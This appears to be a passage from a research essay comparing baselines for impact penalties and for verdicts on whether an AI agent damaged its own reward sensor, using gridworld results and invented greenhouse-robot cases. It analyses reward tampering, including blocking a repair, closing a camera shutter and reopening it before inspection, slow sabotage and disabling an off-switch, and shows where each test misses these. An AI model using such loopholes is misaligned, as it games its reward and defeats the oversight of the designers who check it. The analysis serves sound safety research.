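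Unreachability was an exception, since it didn't produce interference even with the starting-state baseline. The agent can never get back to the starting state in this world, so the penalty is always at its maximum of 1 and has no influence on what the agent does. This is why there was no interference, not because unreachability could distinguish the agent's effects from the diner's. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna attributes the result to a quirk of the gridworld.

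In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline and either discounted unreachability or relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, then put the vase back on the belt to break, and scored 0.

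The vase breaks in the comparison world because the agent does nothing there. An agent that has rescued the vase would need a few steps to break it, so states with a broken vase are slightly harder to reach than from the baseline. The agent therefore receives a small penalty at every remaining step unless it lets the vase break. Letting it break would be an example of *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes an effect of its own actions to return to the baseline.

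Not every distance led to offsetting. Undiscounted unreachability did not penalise the rescue, because the agent could still break the vase later. Neither did undiscounted relative reachability when it counted only losses. With absolute differences, the agent always put the vase back, because a rescue makes states with an intact vase reachable and this distance penalises gains as well as losses. Discounted attainable utility with truncation gave mixed results, probably because the learning had not converged.

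Stepwise inaction avoided offsetting with every distance measure. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off if the agent then does nothing, so the baseline also contains a rescued vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the rescue only once, at the same step as it earns the reward. The starting-state baseline also avoided offsetting here, because the vase is intact at the start.

The vase result depends partly on an odd reward, however. The agent earns points for the act of rescuing the vase and loses nothing if the vase breaks later. In an early version, it rescued the same vase repeatedly to collect more points, until Krakovna changed the world so that an agent that put the vase back could never catch up with it. Rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is whole would remove the incentive to offset, and Krakovna told AXRP that she was less excited about this test than she had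 been. A better task reward would not fix the starting-state baseline's problem in the sushi world as easily, because the agent's task there has nothing to do with the sushi.

Turner found the same pattern with agents that planned nine steps ahead and measured distance with 30 randomly generated reward functions. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. With stepwise inaction, it did neither.

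### Later choices of baseline

Researchers still adopt stepwise inaction for these reasons. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent can smash vats to shorten its route, but it is penalised when an action leaves it worse off than the no-op would have, averaged over random reward functions. In the simplest layout, 99.5% of the vats stayed intact with this penalty and 3.8% without it. Tong and colleagues reject the starting-state baseline because it penalises changes the agent didn't make, and the inaction baseline because its penalties accumulate. Their ablation experiments remove parts of the reward but don't vary the baseline, so the paper relies on the earlier comparison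 of baselines without retesting it.

Krakovna has moved away from stepwise inaction, which discourages an agent from undoing anything it has done, even things it ought to undo, such as leaving the front door open. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) favours combining the inaction baseline with a task reward that covers what the agent is meant to achieve. Where designers can't improve the reward, the post suggests a hybrid that restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. After the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, the comparison would start from a world in which the vase is already safe.

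The hybrid works only if rewards are rare and mark the completion of something. The greenhouse robot gets a reward at every step, so for it the hybrid would be the same as stepwise inaction. The hybrid is also risky when the reward sensor may be faulty. If the sensor broke and then signalled success, the comparison would restart just after the break, and the damage would become part of the baseline.

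Another proposal compares the new state with the present one. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this with a "symbolic inaction" that leaves the world exactly as it is. The agent can't take this action, which exists only in the penalty calculation. There is no need to find or simulate a harmless no-op, but the world's own changes now count as the agent's. In the greenhouse example, the number of wet trays goes 3, 2, 2, 1. Comparing each number with the one before penalizes the robot for both drives, because a tray dried out during each, but not for the spray, because evaporation cancelled out the water. This misattribution matters less in the one-round game for which Nayebi introduces the idea, since the world has little time to change on its own.

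In the comments under Vika's post, Turner likes the same baseline but warns that it would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down. The agent is switched on in the present state, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change. Nayebi's design has a separate, more heavily weighted term that rewards the agent for waiting for a human's decision.

### From a penalty to a verdict

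The greenhouse designers want to know whether the robot damaged its camera, which is a different aim from training it to be careful. They can take the baseline from the penalty formula as it stands, but they don't need a distance over the whole state of the world. The only thing that matters is whether the sensor is sound. A baseline charges the agent at step *t* if

the sensor is sound in s′ₜ and damaged in sₜ,

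and clears it otherwise. There is no task reward to weigh against the damage, so β drops out too.

This test is coarse, and a similarly coarse measure caused trouble in another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds. A box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or to the side, where the agent can still move it. The unreachability measure gives the maximum penalty in both cases, and agents using it pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. A yes-or-no test likewise treats a smear on the lens and a smashed camera the same. The designers have to decide beforehand how much distortion counts as damage.

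We use a penalty to influence what an agent will do and a verdict to assess what it did. This difference affects how much interference and offsetting should count against a baseline. Interference comes from a mistake about causes, as when the starting-state penalty penalizes the agent for sushi that someone else ate. A verdict based on the starting state would be wrong for the same reason.

Offsetting starts from a correct finding that the vase is whole because the agent rescued it. The problem arises only when the agent is penalized for that difference. There is no reason to penalize a rescue when judging damage, so the main argument for preferring stepwise inaction to inaction is much weaker here. But the inaction baseline has a weakness for judging damage. If the agent puts the rescued vase back on the belt, the vase ends up broken both in the actual world and in the one where the agent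 did nothing, so the comparison shows no damage. Stepwise inaction would attribute the damage to the agent, provided the comparison runs far enough ahead for the vase to reach the end of the belt.

This all assumes that the designers don't use the verdict to train the robot. If they deduct points whenever they find the robot responsible for damage under a baseline, the verdict becomes a penalty again. A robot that lost points under the starting-state baseline would then have a reason to keep the gardener away from the camera.

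Stepwise inaction is also easier to use in training, because it depends only on the previous state. The inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the start, which standard learning methods handle less readily. This matters less to an investigator who has a complete log, but a simulator's errors still have more time to grow when it simulates a whole morning of inaction instead of a single step.

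Judging whether an agent damaged its reward sensor also doesn't require Turner's assumptions about a well-arranged world. Those assumptions explain why an agent should stay close to a baseline state, but a verdict about damage doesn't require the agent to stay close to any state. In a reply to a reader, Vika describes the baseline as what happens by default, as opposed to what should happen, and that description is enough for a verdict.

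In recent work, Marklund and colleagues judge agents instead of penalising them. They compare the agent's performance with a history in which it is never deployed, which has its own transition rule and starts from the state in which the agent becomes available. They call the expected value of this history, according to the designers' true preferences, the *baseline value*, and class any performance below it as detrimental. The comparison begins at the same moment as an inaction baseline, but it concerns the total value of each history. A robot that ruined its camera but saved all the seedlings could therefore score well above the baseline value. That score would show that deploying the robot was worthwhile, but not whether it had broken the camera.

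*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does not use a do-nothing comparison. It tests language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark specifies which changes the user has authorised. A program extracts every successful change from the record of the agent's actions and counts the unauthorised ones as collateral damage. Eleven models produced such damage in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

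The method works because each change the agent makes to a mailbox or calendar is recorded as the agent's action, so nobody has to work out who caused it. But like the list of permitted state-action pairs for the camera, it can establish only a breach, not damage. The greenhouse robot's log would show only a permitted spray followed by a dark picture, with nothing to connect the two.

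## Applying the three baselines to a damaged sensor

The starting-state, inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines all lead to the same verdict on the splashed lens, so we need cases designed to show where their verdicts differ. The five below are invented, but each takes its mechanism from a test world or thought experiment that researchers devised to study side effects or reward hacking. In a sixth case, the camera gradually gets worse, and the judge has to decide how much of the error to attribute to the robot.

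### The verdict rule

As before, a baseline charges the robot if the camera is damaged in fact and sound in the comparison state. Suppose a judge looks at the camera at noon, which is step *T*. The *k* in sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ again counts the robot's real actions before it starts to idle. The robot is charged under

- the starting-state baseline, if the camera is damaged in s_T and sound in s₀
- the inaction baseline, if it is damaged in s_T and sound in s_T⁽⁰⁾
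- the stepwise-inaction baseline, if at any step *t* up to *T* it is damaged in sₜ and sound in sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

The judge applies the first two tests once, at noon, but has to repeat the stepwise test for every step of the morning. Suppose the robot muddies the lens at step 3 and drives away at step 4. After step 4 the lens is muddy whether the robot drove or idled, so a judge who made only that comparison would clear the robot. Lindner and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline leaves out everything the agent did before the previous step. Repeating the test covers those earlier actions one at a time. For now, each comparison stops immediately after the action.

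A camera counts as undamaged if its picture still shows which trays are wet. Moving it is not damage as long as the whole row stays in view.

### Five constructed cases

In case 1, the robot sprays mud on the lens at step 3, and the mud stays there. The lens was clean at dawn. It would have been clean at noon if the robot had idled all morning, and clean after step 3 if the robot had idled for only that step. Under all three baselines, the robot therefore counts as having damaged the sensor. The baselines give the same result because only the robot affects the lens, so it doesn't matter when the comparison begins.

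The greenhouse resembles the tomato-watering world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent there earns reward for the number of tomato plants that look watered, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. One cell holds a bucket. An agent that walks into that cell has the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered. The agent must choose left, right, up or down at each step, so a judge would need to add a no-op before using either inaction baseline. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) adds one in its adaptation of another of these gridworlds. With a no-op, the stepwise test penalizes the agent for walking into the bucket but not for staying there, because idling would also leave it under the bucket. An agent that stays for ninety steps therefore gets the same single penalty as one that leaves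 after the first.

Trained agents also block cameras. *MONA* (2025) describes Camera Dropbox, a gridworld in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can collect the reward more than once. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released training results that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning finished with a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% and behaved as intended only 7.7% of the time. The boxes move only when the agent pushes them, so this is also case 1. All three baselines would count the blocked view against the agent. The stepwise test would do so at the push that blocks the view, not at the earlier pushes that brought the box alongside.

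In case 2, condensation clouds the lens while the robot is watering trays at the far end of the row. The lens was clean at dawn, so under the starting-state baseline the robot counts as having damaged it. The lens would have clouded just the same if the robot had idled all morning or for that one step, so under the other two baselines the robot doesn't count as having damaged it.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this mistake with a clock, whose hands move whatever the agent does. The sushi world has the same structure, with a diner in place of the weather. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a catalogue of such puzzles, describes a version in which a robot folds laundry while its owner eats sushi in the next room. It also notes that whitelisting has trouble here. A whitelist names the changes that may occur, and the agent must prevent all others. If the list for the greenhouse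 allowed wet soil but not a cloudy lens, the robot would be at fault when the weather clouded the lens.

In case 3, the lens is already cloudy at dawn. At step 2 a technician reaches up to wipe it, but the robot drives into the technician's path and the technician gives up. Under the starting-state baseline, the robot doesn't count as having damaged its sensor, because the lens was no better at dawn. A robot whose sensor was faulty at the start can never count as having damaged it under this baseline, even if the robot goes on to smash the sensor. Under the inaction baseline, the robot does count as having damaged its sensor, because the technician would have cleaned the lens if the robot had idled all morning. The stepwise baseline gives the same result, because idling at step 2 would have been enough.

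This case resembles the gridworld in which an agent blocked a pallet because it was penalized for changes from the starting state. Blocking the pallet kept the world as it was at the start. Blocking the technician did too, so by the starting-state baseline the robot did not damage its sensor.

The lens in case 3 was cloudy before the robot moved, so the robot should be accused of keeping the sensor damaged rather than of damaging it. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to a reward function as reward tampering, and one of their examples is an agent that avoids having its reward function corrected. Keeping a technician away from a faulty sensor seems close enough to count too.

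The stepwise verdict also depends on timing. Suppose the robot had parked in the technician's way at step 1 and then idled through step 2. At step 1 the technician hasn't arrived, so the lens is cloudy whether or not the robot parks there. At step 2 the robot takes the no-op, so the test compares the no-op with itself. The robot would therefore pass at both steps. Turner and colleagues, and later Tong and colleagues, consider it an advantage that this baseline never penalizes an agent for not acting. For a judge it is a loophole, because a robot can obstruct a repair by getting into position early and then doing nothing.

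In case 4, the camera hangs from a rail below a broken pane, and a dead branch is about to fall through the gap and smash the camera. At step 1 the robot slides the camera along the rail to safety, with the whole row still in view. The branch falls at step 2 and misses the camera. At step 4 the robot smashes the camera.

Under the starting-state baseline, the robot counts as having damaged the camera, because the camera was intact at dawn. Under the inaction baseline it does not, because the branch would have smashed the camera if the robot had idled all morning. Under the stepwise baseline it does, because the camera was safe by step 4 and would have stayed safe if the robot had idled for one more step.

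This case is modeled on the vase on the conveyor belt, which the agent rescues and then puts back to break. Leike and colleagues had already warned that an inaction baseline, though intuitive and easy to specify, causes problems when the default outcome is bad. The inaction verdict is right that the owners are no worse off for having had the robot, but wrong about tampering, because the robot destroyed a working camera that nothing else threatened any longer. The starting-state baseline gives the right verdict only by luck, since it would also have counted the damage against the robot if the branch had smashed the camera and the robot had never touched it.

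In case 5, the robot unbolts the camera at step 1 and holds it in place, still aimed at the row. At step 2 it opens its gripper, and the camera falls and breaks. The gripper needs power to stay closed, so the camera would also have fallen if the robot had taken the no-op at step 2.

The starting-state and inaction baselines both charge the robot, since the camera was intact at dawn and would still be on its bracket if the robot had idled all morning. The stepwise baseline clears it. After step 1 the camera is sound in fact and in the comparison. After step 2 it is broken in both. The robot has destroyed the camera in two steps, and neither step meets the test. (A test that ran both histories a little further before comparing them would charge the robot for removing the bolts.)

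Vika gives the example of a car that earns a reward for reaching the end of a straight road. The car has to accelerate to get there, and then it keeps rolling if the agent takes the no-op. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. By the time the car nears the light, running it is the default outcome, so a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to brake. The inaction baseline compares this with a car that never set off, so it penalises the agent for hitting the pedestrian.

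A puzzle in *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, credited to Adam Gleave, works in the same way. A system has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start running, but hasn't yet added the safety features. If the system stops now, the plant will leak radiation, so the leak is the default outcome under a stepwise baseline. The no-op is also harmful in the earlier example of coffee spilled on a winding road, but the danger there comes from the road, whereas in case 5 and Gleave's puzzle the agent created it.

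| Case | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot sprays the lens | charged | charged | charged |
| 2. The lens clouds over by itself | charged | cleared | cleared |
| 3. The robot blocks the technician | cleared | charged | charged |
| 4. The robot saves the camera, then smashes it | charged | cleared | charged |
| 5. The robot unbolts the camera, then drops it | charged | charged | cleared |

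The starting-state baseline gives a different result from the inaction baseline in cases 2, 3 and 4, and from the stepwise inaction baseline in cases 2, 3 and 5. The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines give different results in cases 4 and 5.

### When the damage is a matter of degree

A yes-or-no test can't handle a sensor that was already getting worse when the robot damaged it further. Suppose dust settles on the lens and darkens the picture. Let the camera's error be the number of trays by which the program overcounts, averaged over many pictures. The error starts at 0 and grows by 0.5 at each step. At step 3 the robot smears the lens, which adds 3 to the error. The smear is sticky, so from then on dust collects twice as fast and adds 1.0 per step. The robot does nothing else to the lens, and the judge looks at it after step 4.

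| After step | Actual error | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline | Actual minus stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline attributes the whole error of 5.5 to the robot, because the lens was clean at the start. The inaction baseline attributes 5.5 − 2.0 = 3.5 to the robot, and the stepwise baseline attributes 3.0, the sum of the last column.

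The starting-state figure is too high by 2.0, the error from dust that would have settled anyway. The other two figures differ by 0.5 because of step 4, when the error grew by 1.0 and the smear caused half of that growth. The stepwise comparison for step 4 starts from the state after step 3, when the smear was already on the lens. The smear would have made dust collect twice as fast even if the robot had idled during step 4, so the baseline also includes the extra 0.5 and the subtraction removes it.

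The final error can be divided into what the robot's actions added at the time and what the no-op would have added from each state the robot was actually in:

5.5 = 3.0 + (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0)

The stepwise baseline attributes all 2.5 in the brackets to the world, although the dust would have added only 2.0 if the robot had idled from the beginning. If the smear had not been sticky, the final error would have been 5.0 and both baselines would have attributed 3.0 to the robot.

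The gap grows with time. If the judge waits until *n* steps after the smear, the inaction charge is 3 + 0.5*n*, while the stepwise charge is still 3. After six steps, the stepwise charge covers only half of the error the robot caused.

The stepwise baseline can also charge the robot too much. Suppose the smear dries into a film that dust can't stick to, so the error stops growing. The final error is then 4.5, and the inaction baseline charges the robot with 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5. The stepwise charge is again 3.0, because it doesn't subtract the error that the film prevented by keeping dust off.

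Designers may want both the right total and a record of when the damage occurred. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty, taken from earlier work, that suits this purpose. At each step it measures the change in distance from the baseline instead of the distance itself, so the total over a whole history depends only on the final state. With the inaction baseline and no discounting, the distances in the greenhouse are 0, 0, 3.0 and 3.5. The changes are 0, 0, 3.0 and 0.5, which add up to the final distance of 3.5. The last 0.5 appears at a step when the robot may have been idle, so the judge still has to trace it back to the smear.

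Turner and colleagues found a much larger shortfall in an example about an off-switch. Someone shuts the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. They measure the effect of disabling the switch by the agent's ability to collect a reward for every step it is still running. Compared with shutdown, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 250 at the value of 0.996 used in their experiments. Compared with a single no-op, the penalty is only 1, because an agent that idles for one step can still disable the switch at the next.

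The comparison falls short for slightly different reasons in the two examples. With the dust, the comparison state already contains the harm, while with the off-switch, it leaves the agent free to do the harm a moment later. In both, a one-step comparison is too short to show the difference. The off-switch agent that compared single steps kept disabling the switch unless the penalty was so heavy that it no longer completed its ordinary tasks either. A version that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone at the normal penalty setting.

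### Which verdict to distrust

Each baseline has a typical way of charging the robot wrongly and a typical way of clearing it wrongly.

| Baseline | Wrongly charges the robot when | Wrongly clears the robot when |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | something else damaged the sensor | the sensor was faulty at the start and the robot prevented its repair |
| Inaction | a long spell of idleness would have led someone to repair the sensor | the robot saved the sensor from one danger and later destroyed it |
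| Stepwise inaction | the robot disturbed the sensor for a moment and left it sound | the robot had already made its own no-op harmful |

Two of these errors don't appear in the five cases. To see the inaction baseline's error, suppose fog covers the lens late in the morning, after the robot has been watering since dawn. If the robot had idled all that time, the seedlings would have wilted, and a gardener would have come to check on them and wiped the lens. Under the inaction baseline, the robot therefore counts as responsible for the fogged lens. A single idle step would not have brought anyone, so the robot does not count as responsible under the stepwise baseline.

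Suppose the robot drives past the camera and its mast covers the lens for one step. The view would have stayed clear if the robot had idled, so the test with the stepwise baseline counts this as damage, even though the camera is working perfectly at noon. That result is wrong only if the designers don't mind a single false reading. They probably should mind if the robot parks in front of the lens at every opportunity.

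To decide which verdict to distrust, the judge should first find out whether the sensor changes when the robot leaves it alone. A day of readings without the robot will show this, and the designers also need those readings to check the no-op. If the readings remain accurate, the starting-state and inaction baselines give the same verdict, and the judge can use the starting state, which requires only a record of the camera's condition at dawn, not a simulator. If the readings get worse or better by themselves, the starting-state verdict is unreliable even when it happens to be right, as in case 4.

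The judge should then check whether the robot had changed its own later options before the damage occurred. In case 5 it had removed its harmless no-op, since idling now meant dropping the camera. If the stepwise baseline clears the robot in such a case, the judge should distrust that result and look at the inaction baseline's verdict. In case 4 the robot had created an opportunity for itself, because without the rescue there would have been no camera left to smash. If the inaction baseline clears the robot there, the judge should distrust that result and look at the stepwise verdict. If the robot had done neither, the two baselines will usually agree, unless a second cause would have destroyed the sensor later anyway.

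A majority vote of the three baselines is not a reliable substitute for these checks. It would give the right verdict in all five cases, but only because each case was built so that at most one baseline goes wrong. It fails for the fog and the gardener, where the verdicts are charged, charged and cleared, as in case 5, but the robot is innocent. It also fails for the robot that parks in the technician's way a step early, where the verdicts are cleared, charged and cleared, so the vote wrongly clears the robot.

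The hardest combination is of cases 4 and 5. At step 1 the robot unbolts the camera and lifts it out of the branch's path, keeping it aimed at the row. The branch falls at step 2. At step 3 the robot opens its gripper and the camera breaks on the floor. The robot is not charged under the inaction baseline, because the branch would have smashed the camera, or under the stepwise baseline, because the no-op would also have dropped it. The robot is charged only under the starting-state baseline, as it was for the fog in case 2.

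Starting the comparison at a moment in between doesn't help. If the robot idles from step 1, the branch hits the camera, and if it idles from step 2 or 3, the gripper opens. To count the damage against this robot, the designers need a different inaction policy, such as safely putting down whatever it is holding. With that policy, the camera ends up intact if the comparison starts after the branch has fallen.

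## Damage that appears later, and damage that is repaired

Most of the comparisons so far stop as soon as the robot has acted. That works for mud, which reaches the lens at once, but some damage takes time to appear. Suppose the robot loosens a screw in the camera's bracket at step 1 and goes back to its trays. The bracket holds until step 4, when it gives way and the camera falls and breaks.

The stepwise test never counts this damage against the robot. After step 1, the camera works whether the robot loosened the screw or took the no-op. After step 4, it is broken either way, because the comparison for step 4 starts from the state after step 3, when the screw was already loose. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. When the vase hits the ground, a broken vase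 is already the default outcome.

### Running both histories forward

The usual remedy is to look ahead from the moment of the action, as the future-inaction baseline does. An *inaction rollout* is the sequence of states that follows a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. The judge runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the comparison state, then looks for damage that appears only in the first. In a comment under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna describes making this comparison at every later step, not just at one chosen horizon.

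Krakovna and colleagues combine all the later comparisons into one number, the *rollout value*. Their formula accepts any measure of how good a state is. For a verdict on the camera, let V(*s*) be 1 if the camera is sound in state *s* and 0 if it is damaged. Then

RV(*s*) = (1 − γ) · [V(*s*) + γV(I(*s*)) + γ²V(I²(*s*)) + …]

where γ is the discount factor and Iᵏ(*s*) is the state after *k* no-ops. The factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0, for a camera that is damaged throughout, and 1, for one that is sound throughout. The charge for an action is the rollout value of the comparison state minus that of the actual state.

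Take γ = 0.9. If the robot had taken the no-op at step 1, the camera would have stayed sound, so the comparison state has a rollout value of 1. The actual rollout looks like this:

| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera after loosening | sound | sound | sound | broken | broken | broken |
| Weight, 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.0729 | 0.0656 | … |

The weights from the third step onwards add up to 0.9³, or 0.729. That is the penalty for loosening the screw, and it applies at step 1, when the robot loosened it.

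Turner and colleagues also run both rollouts forward, but compare them only at time step 9. This is easier to compute, but the result depends on the moment chosen. Two steps after the robot loosens the screw, the camera still works in both rollouts, so a check then gives no penalty, while a check at five steps gives the full penalty of 1. A single check can also come too late. Suppose the robot dislodges some moss, which covers the lens three steps later and slides off two steps after that. A check at five steps gives no penalty because the lens is clear again, while the discounted sum includes both steps when the lens was covered and gives a penalty of about 0.14.

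Discounting shrinks the penalty for damage that appears late. With γ = 0.9, a fault that takes fifty steps to appear adds only 0.005 to the robot's penalty, so a robot could sabotage its sensor slowly with almost no penalty. With γ = 0.99, the fault adds 0.61. Discounting makes sense for an agent weighing its future, but a judge has little reason to treat a broken camera as less broken because it took longer to break. If the judge only needs a yes or no, it should answer yes whenever the actual rollout contains damage that the baseline rollout lacks, up to some generous time limit.

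The robot might also delay the damage by starting a second robot that will smash the camera later, then taking the no-op forever. A one-step comparison shows almost no difference to penalize, but the camera is later smashed only in the rollout where the second robot was started.

Rollouts also introduce an error because they assume that the robot freezes after its action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the rollout, can't control its landing. Krakovna raises a similar problem with the car on the winding road, where the test can repeatedly penalize the driver for turning the wheel, even though these turns keep the car on the road. In the greenhouse, a robot that loosens the screw to straighten the camera and intends to tighten it a moment later gets the same 0.729 as a saboteur.

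Lindner and colleagues suggest that the rollout after the action could follow the agent's current policy instead. If the judge works afterwards and the world is deterministic, this means using what the robot actually did next. The robot that straightened its camera is then not judged to have damaged it. But this version can date damage too early. If a robot drives at step 2 and sprays the lens at step 7, the continuation after step 2 includes the spray and the idle comparison doesn't, so the test counts the driving as damage.

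### Tightening the screw again

Suppose the robot tightens the screw at step 2, and the camera never falls. The charge for loosening is still 0.729, because the inaction rollout at step 1 does not include this later repair. At step 2, the actual rollout has a value of 1. The comparison rollout leaves the screw loose, with the failure now two steps away, and has a value of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Tightening the screw therefore raises the value by 0.81.

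The verdict depends on how the judge treats that improvement. The totals below discount the second step once so that the two amounts are comparable.

| What counts | Loosening | Tightening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Losses and gains | 0.729 | −0.81 | 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0 |
| All differences | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 1.458 |

Krakovna and colleagues tested two rules, and neither reduces the penalty when the robot makes a repair. If only losses count, the robot keeps a penalty of 0.729 for damage that never occurred. If all differences count, its penalty is twice that of a robot that loosened the screw and left the camera to fall.

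Giving credit makes the total exactly zero, and this is more than a lucky choice of numbers. By the definition of the rollout value, γRV(I(*s*)) = RV(*s*) − (1 − γ)V(*s*). Substitute this into the charge for each step, discount the charge for step *t* by γᵗ, add them all up, and the rollout values in the middle cancel:

total = RV(*s*₀) − (1 − γ) · [V(*s*₀) + γV(*s*₁) + γ²V(*s*₂) + …]

The first term is how well the camera would have fared if the robot had idled from the beginning, and the second is how well it actually fared. So if the stepwise test counts gains as well as losses, it becomes the inaction baseline applied to the whole history. The robot also passes a simpler inaction test that checks the camera only at the end, because the camera is working then in both histories.

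This also brings back the inaction baseline's weakness. In the earlier example, the robot slides the camera out of the way of a branch due to fall at step 2, then smashes the camera at step 4. The rescue lowers its penalty by 0.81 and the smashing raises it by 0.656, both discounted to the start. The total penalty is about −0.15, so the robot gets a net bonus even though it destroyed the camera. The same weakness allowed the agent in the vase experiment to put the vase back on the belt.

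### The door and the wind

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows how this affects an agent that is still deciding what to do. In its example, an agent must go from a house to a store and has to open the front door to leave. If the door stays open, wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The agent can go straight to the store or spend an extra step closing the door first.

Under the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, the agent is penalised when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout where the door is open and stays whole in the rollout where it is closed. This is the intended result, but the agent receives the penalty whether or not it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to use a step to close it.

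The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a history in which the agent stayed at home and the door stayed shut. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase if it leaves the door open, but not if it closes the door. For this reason, the paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode. Its only support for this is the argument above, since none of its gridworld experiments includes a door that the agent should close.

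A test that sets the charge when the agent acts can catch delayed damage early, but it can't account for later repairs. Waiting to see the outcome solves that problem, but it also lets the agent undo things that should stay done. Giving credit for repairs doesn't avoid this trade-off, because the formula for the total adds a credit for closing the door and a credit for rescuing a camera in the same way, without recording whether the agent created the danger.

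### When undoing is desirable

Lindner and colleagues separate good undoing from bad by asking how the effect relates to the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, so it should close it again, but keeping the vase on the conveyor belt intact was the point of the task, so the agent should not then break it. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* makes the same distinction and enforces it through the task reward, which the agent receives for as long as the vase is intact.

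Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. First, a completed task can have harmful effects of its own. A reward for a working camera that is large enough to stop a robot from breaking the camera again may also be large enough to make it keep the lens dry with a heater that scorches the seedlings. Second, many tasks are never complete. Watering is one, because the trays keep drying out and the rewards keep coming in. Third, an agent that earns rewards for as long as the finished work lasts has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

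They suggest using a causal graph instead. When the task is to reach a particular goal state, the nodes that follow from the goal in the graph are consequences of the task, and the agent should not interfere with them. It may undo its effects on everything else. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a goal state.

In the greenhouse, this rule treats changes to the picture differently from changes to the camera. Wet trays make the picture darker, which is a consequence of the task, so the robot shouldn't try to reverse it. Wet trays don't affect the screw, the shutter or the cleanliness of the lens, so if the robot has changed any of these, it should restore them. A robot whose task was to mend the camera shouldn't undo its work, because that would break the camera again.

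Naiff and Goel offer a later, rougher answer with their intermediate starting points, which allow undoing only within a limited window. A robot that promptly tightens the screw then passes the test. Naiff and Goel think even unwanted undoing may do little harm over a short period. But they concede that within the window an agent can still undo what its task was meant to achieve, and that the test still misses damage that appears after the window closes. A robot can therefore pass by rescuing the camera and then smashing it within the window, or by loosening a screw and waiting long enough.

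A judge who can tell faults apart can do better than a time limit by letting a repair cancel only an earlier charge for the same fault. Tightening the screw would then cancel the 0.729 charge. Saving the camera from the branch would earn no credit, because the robot had not put it in danger, so smashing the camera later would count in full. This rule is easy to apply to a screw, but harder to apply if the robot replaces a scratched lens with a new one that is slightly out of focus.

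### A camera that goes dark for ten steps

In the screw example, the screw was tight again before anything went wrong. Suppose instead that the robot closes the camera's shutter at step 1 and opens it at step 11. The picture is black for those ten steps, and the program counts twelve wet trays during them, although only three are wet throughout. Afterwards the camera works as well as before. Whether this counts as tampering depends on what we are judging.

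If damage is judged by the final state, the robot did none. The penalty on changes in distance, applied earlier to the dusty lens, gives this result. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) is the source of this penalty. With discount factor γ, the penalty for the next action is γ*d*ₜ₊₁ − *d*ₜ, where *d*ₜ is the distance from the baseline at step *t*. Let the distance be 1 while the shutter is closed and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 for closing the shutter, −0.1 at each of the next nine steps, and −1 for opening it. Discounted to the first step, these penalties add up to zero.

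This is reasonable for a vase, since people mostly care whether they still have one at the end, but it leaves an obvious way to cheat when the object is a reward sensor. A robot that knows the designers inspect the camera at noon can close the shutter all morning, collect the extra reward, and reopen the shutter just before they arrive.

Judging the whole history penalizes the robot, but the size of the penalty depends on the rule. The simple stepwise test penalizes it once, for closing the shutter. The inaction baseline, applied after every step, penalizes it ten times, because the difference lasts for ten steps. With rollouts and only losses counted, the penalty for closing the shutter is 1, the same as for smashing the camera, because the shutter stays closed in the rollout. Counting gains as well reduces the total to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The repair cancels only part of the penalty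 because it came after ten steps of real darkness.

If only losses count, the robot would do better to rely on a spring to reopen the shutter than to open it itself, even though the camera is dark for just as long. With a spring that reopened the shutter after ten steps, the rollout would include the reopening, so the charge would be 0.65 from the start.

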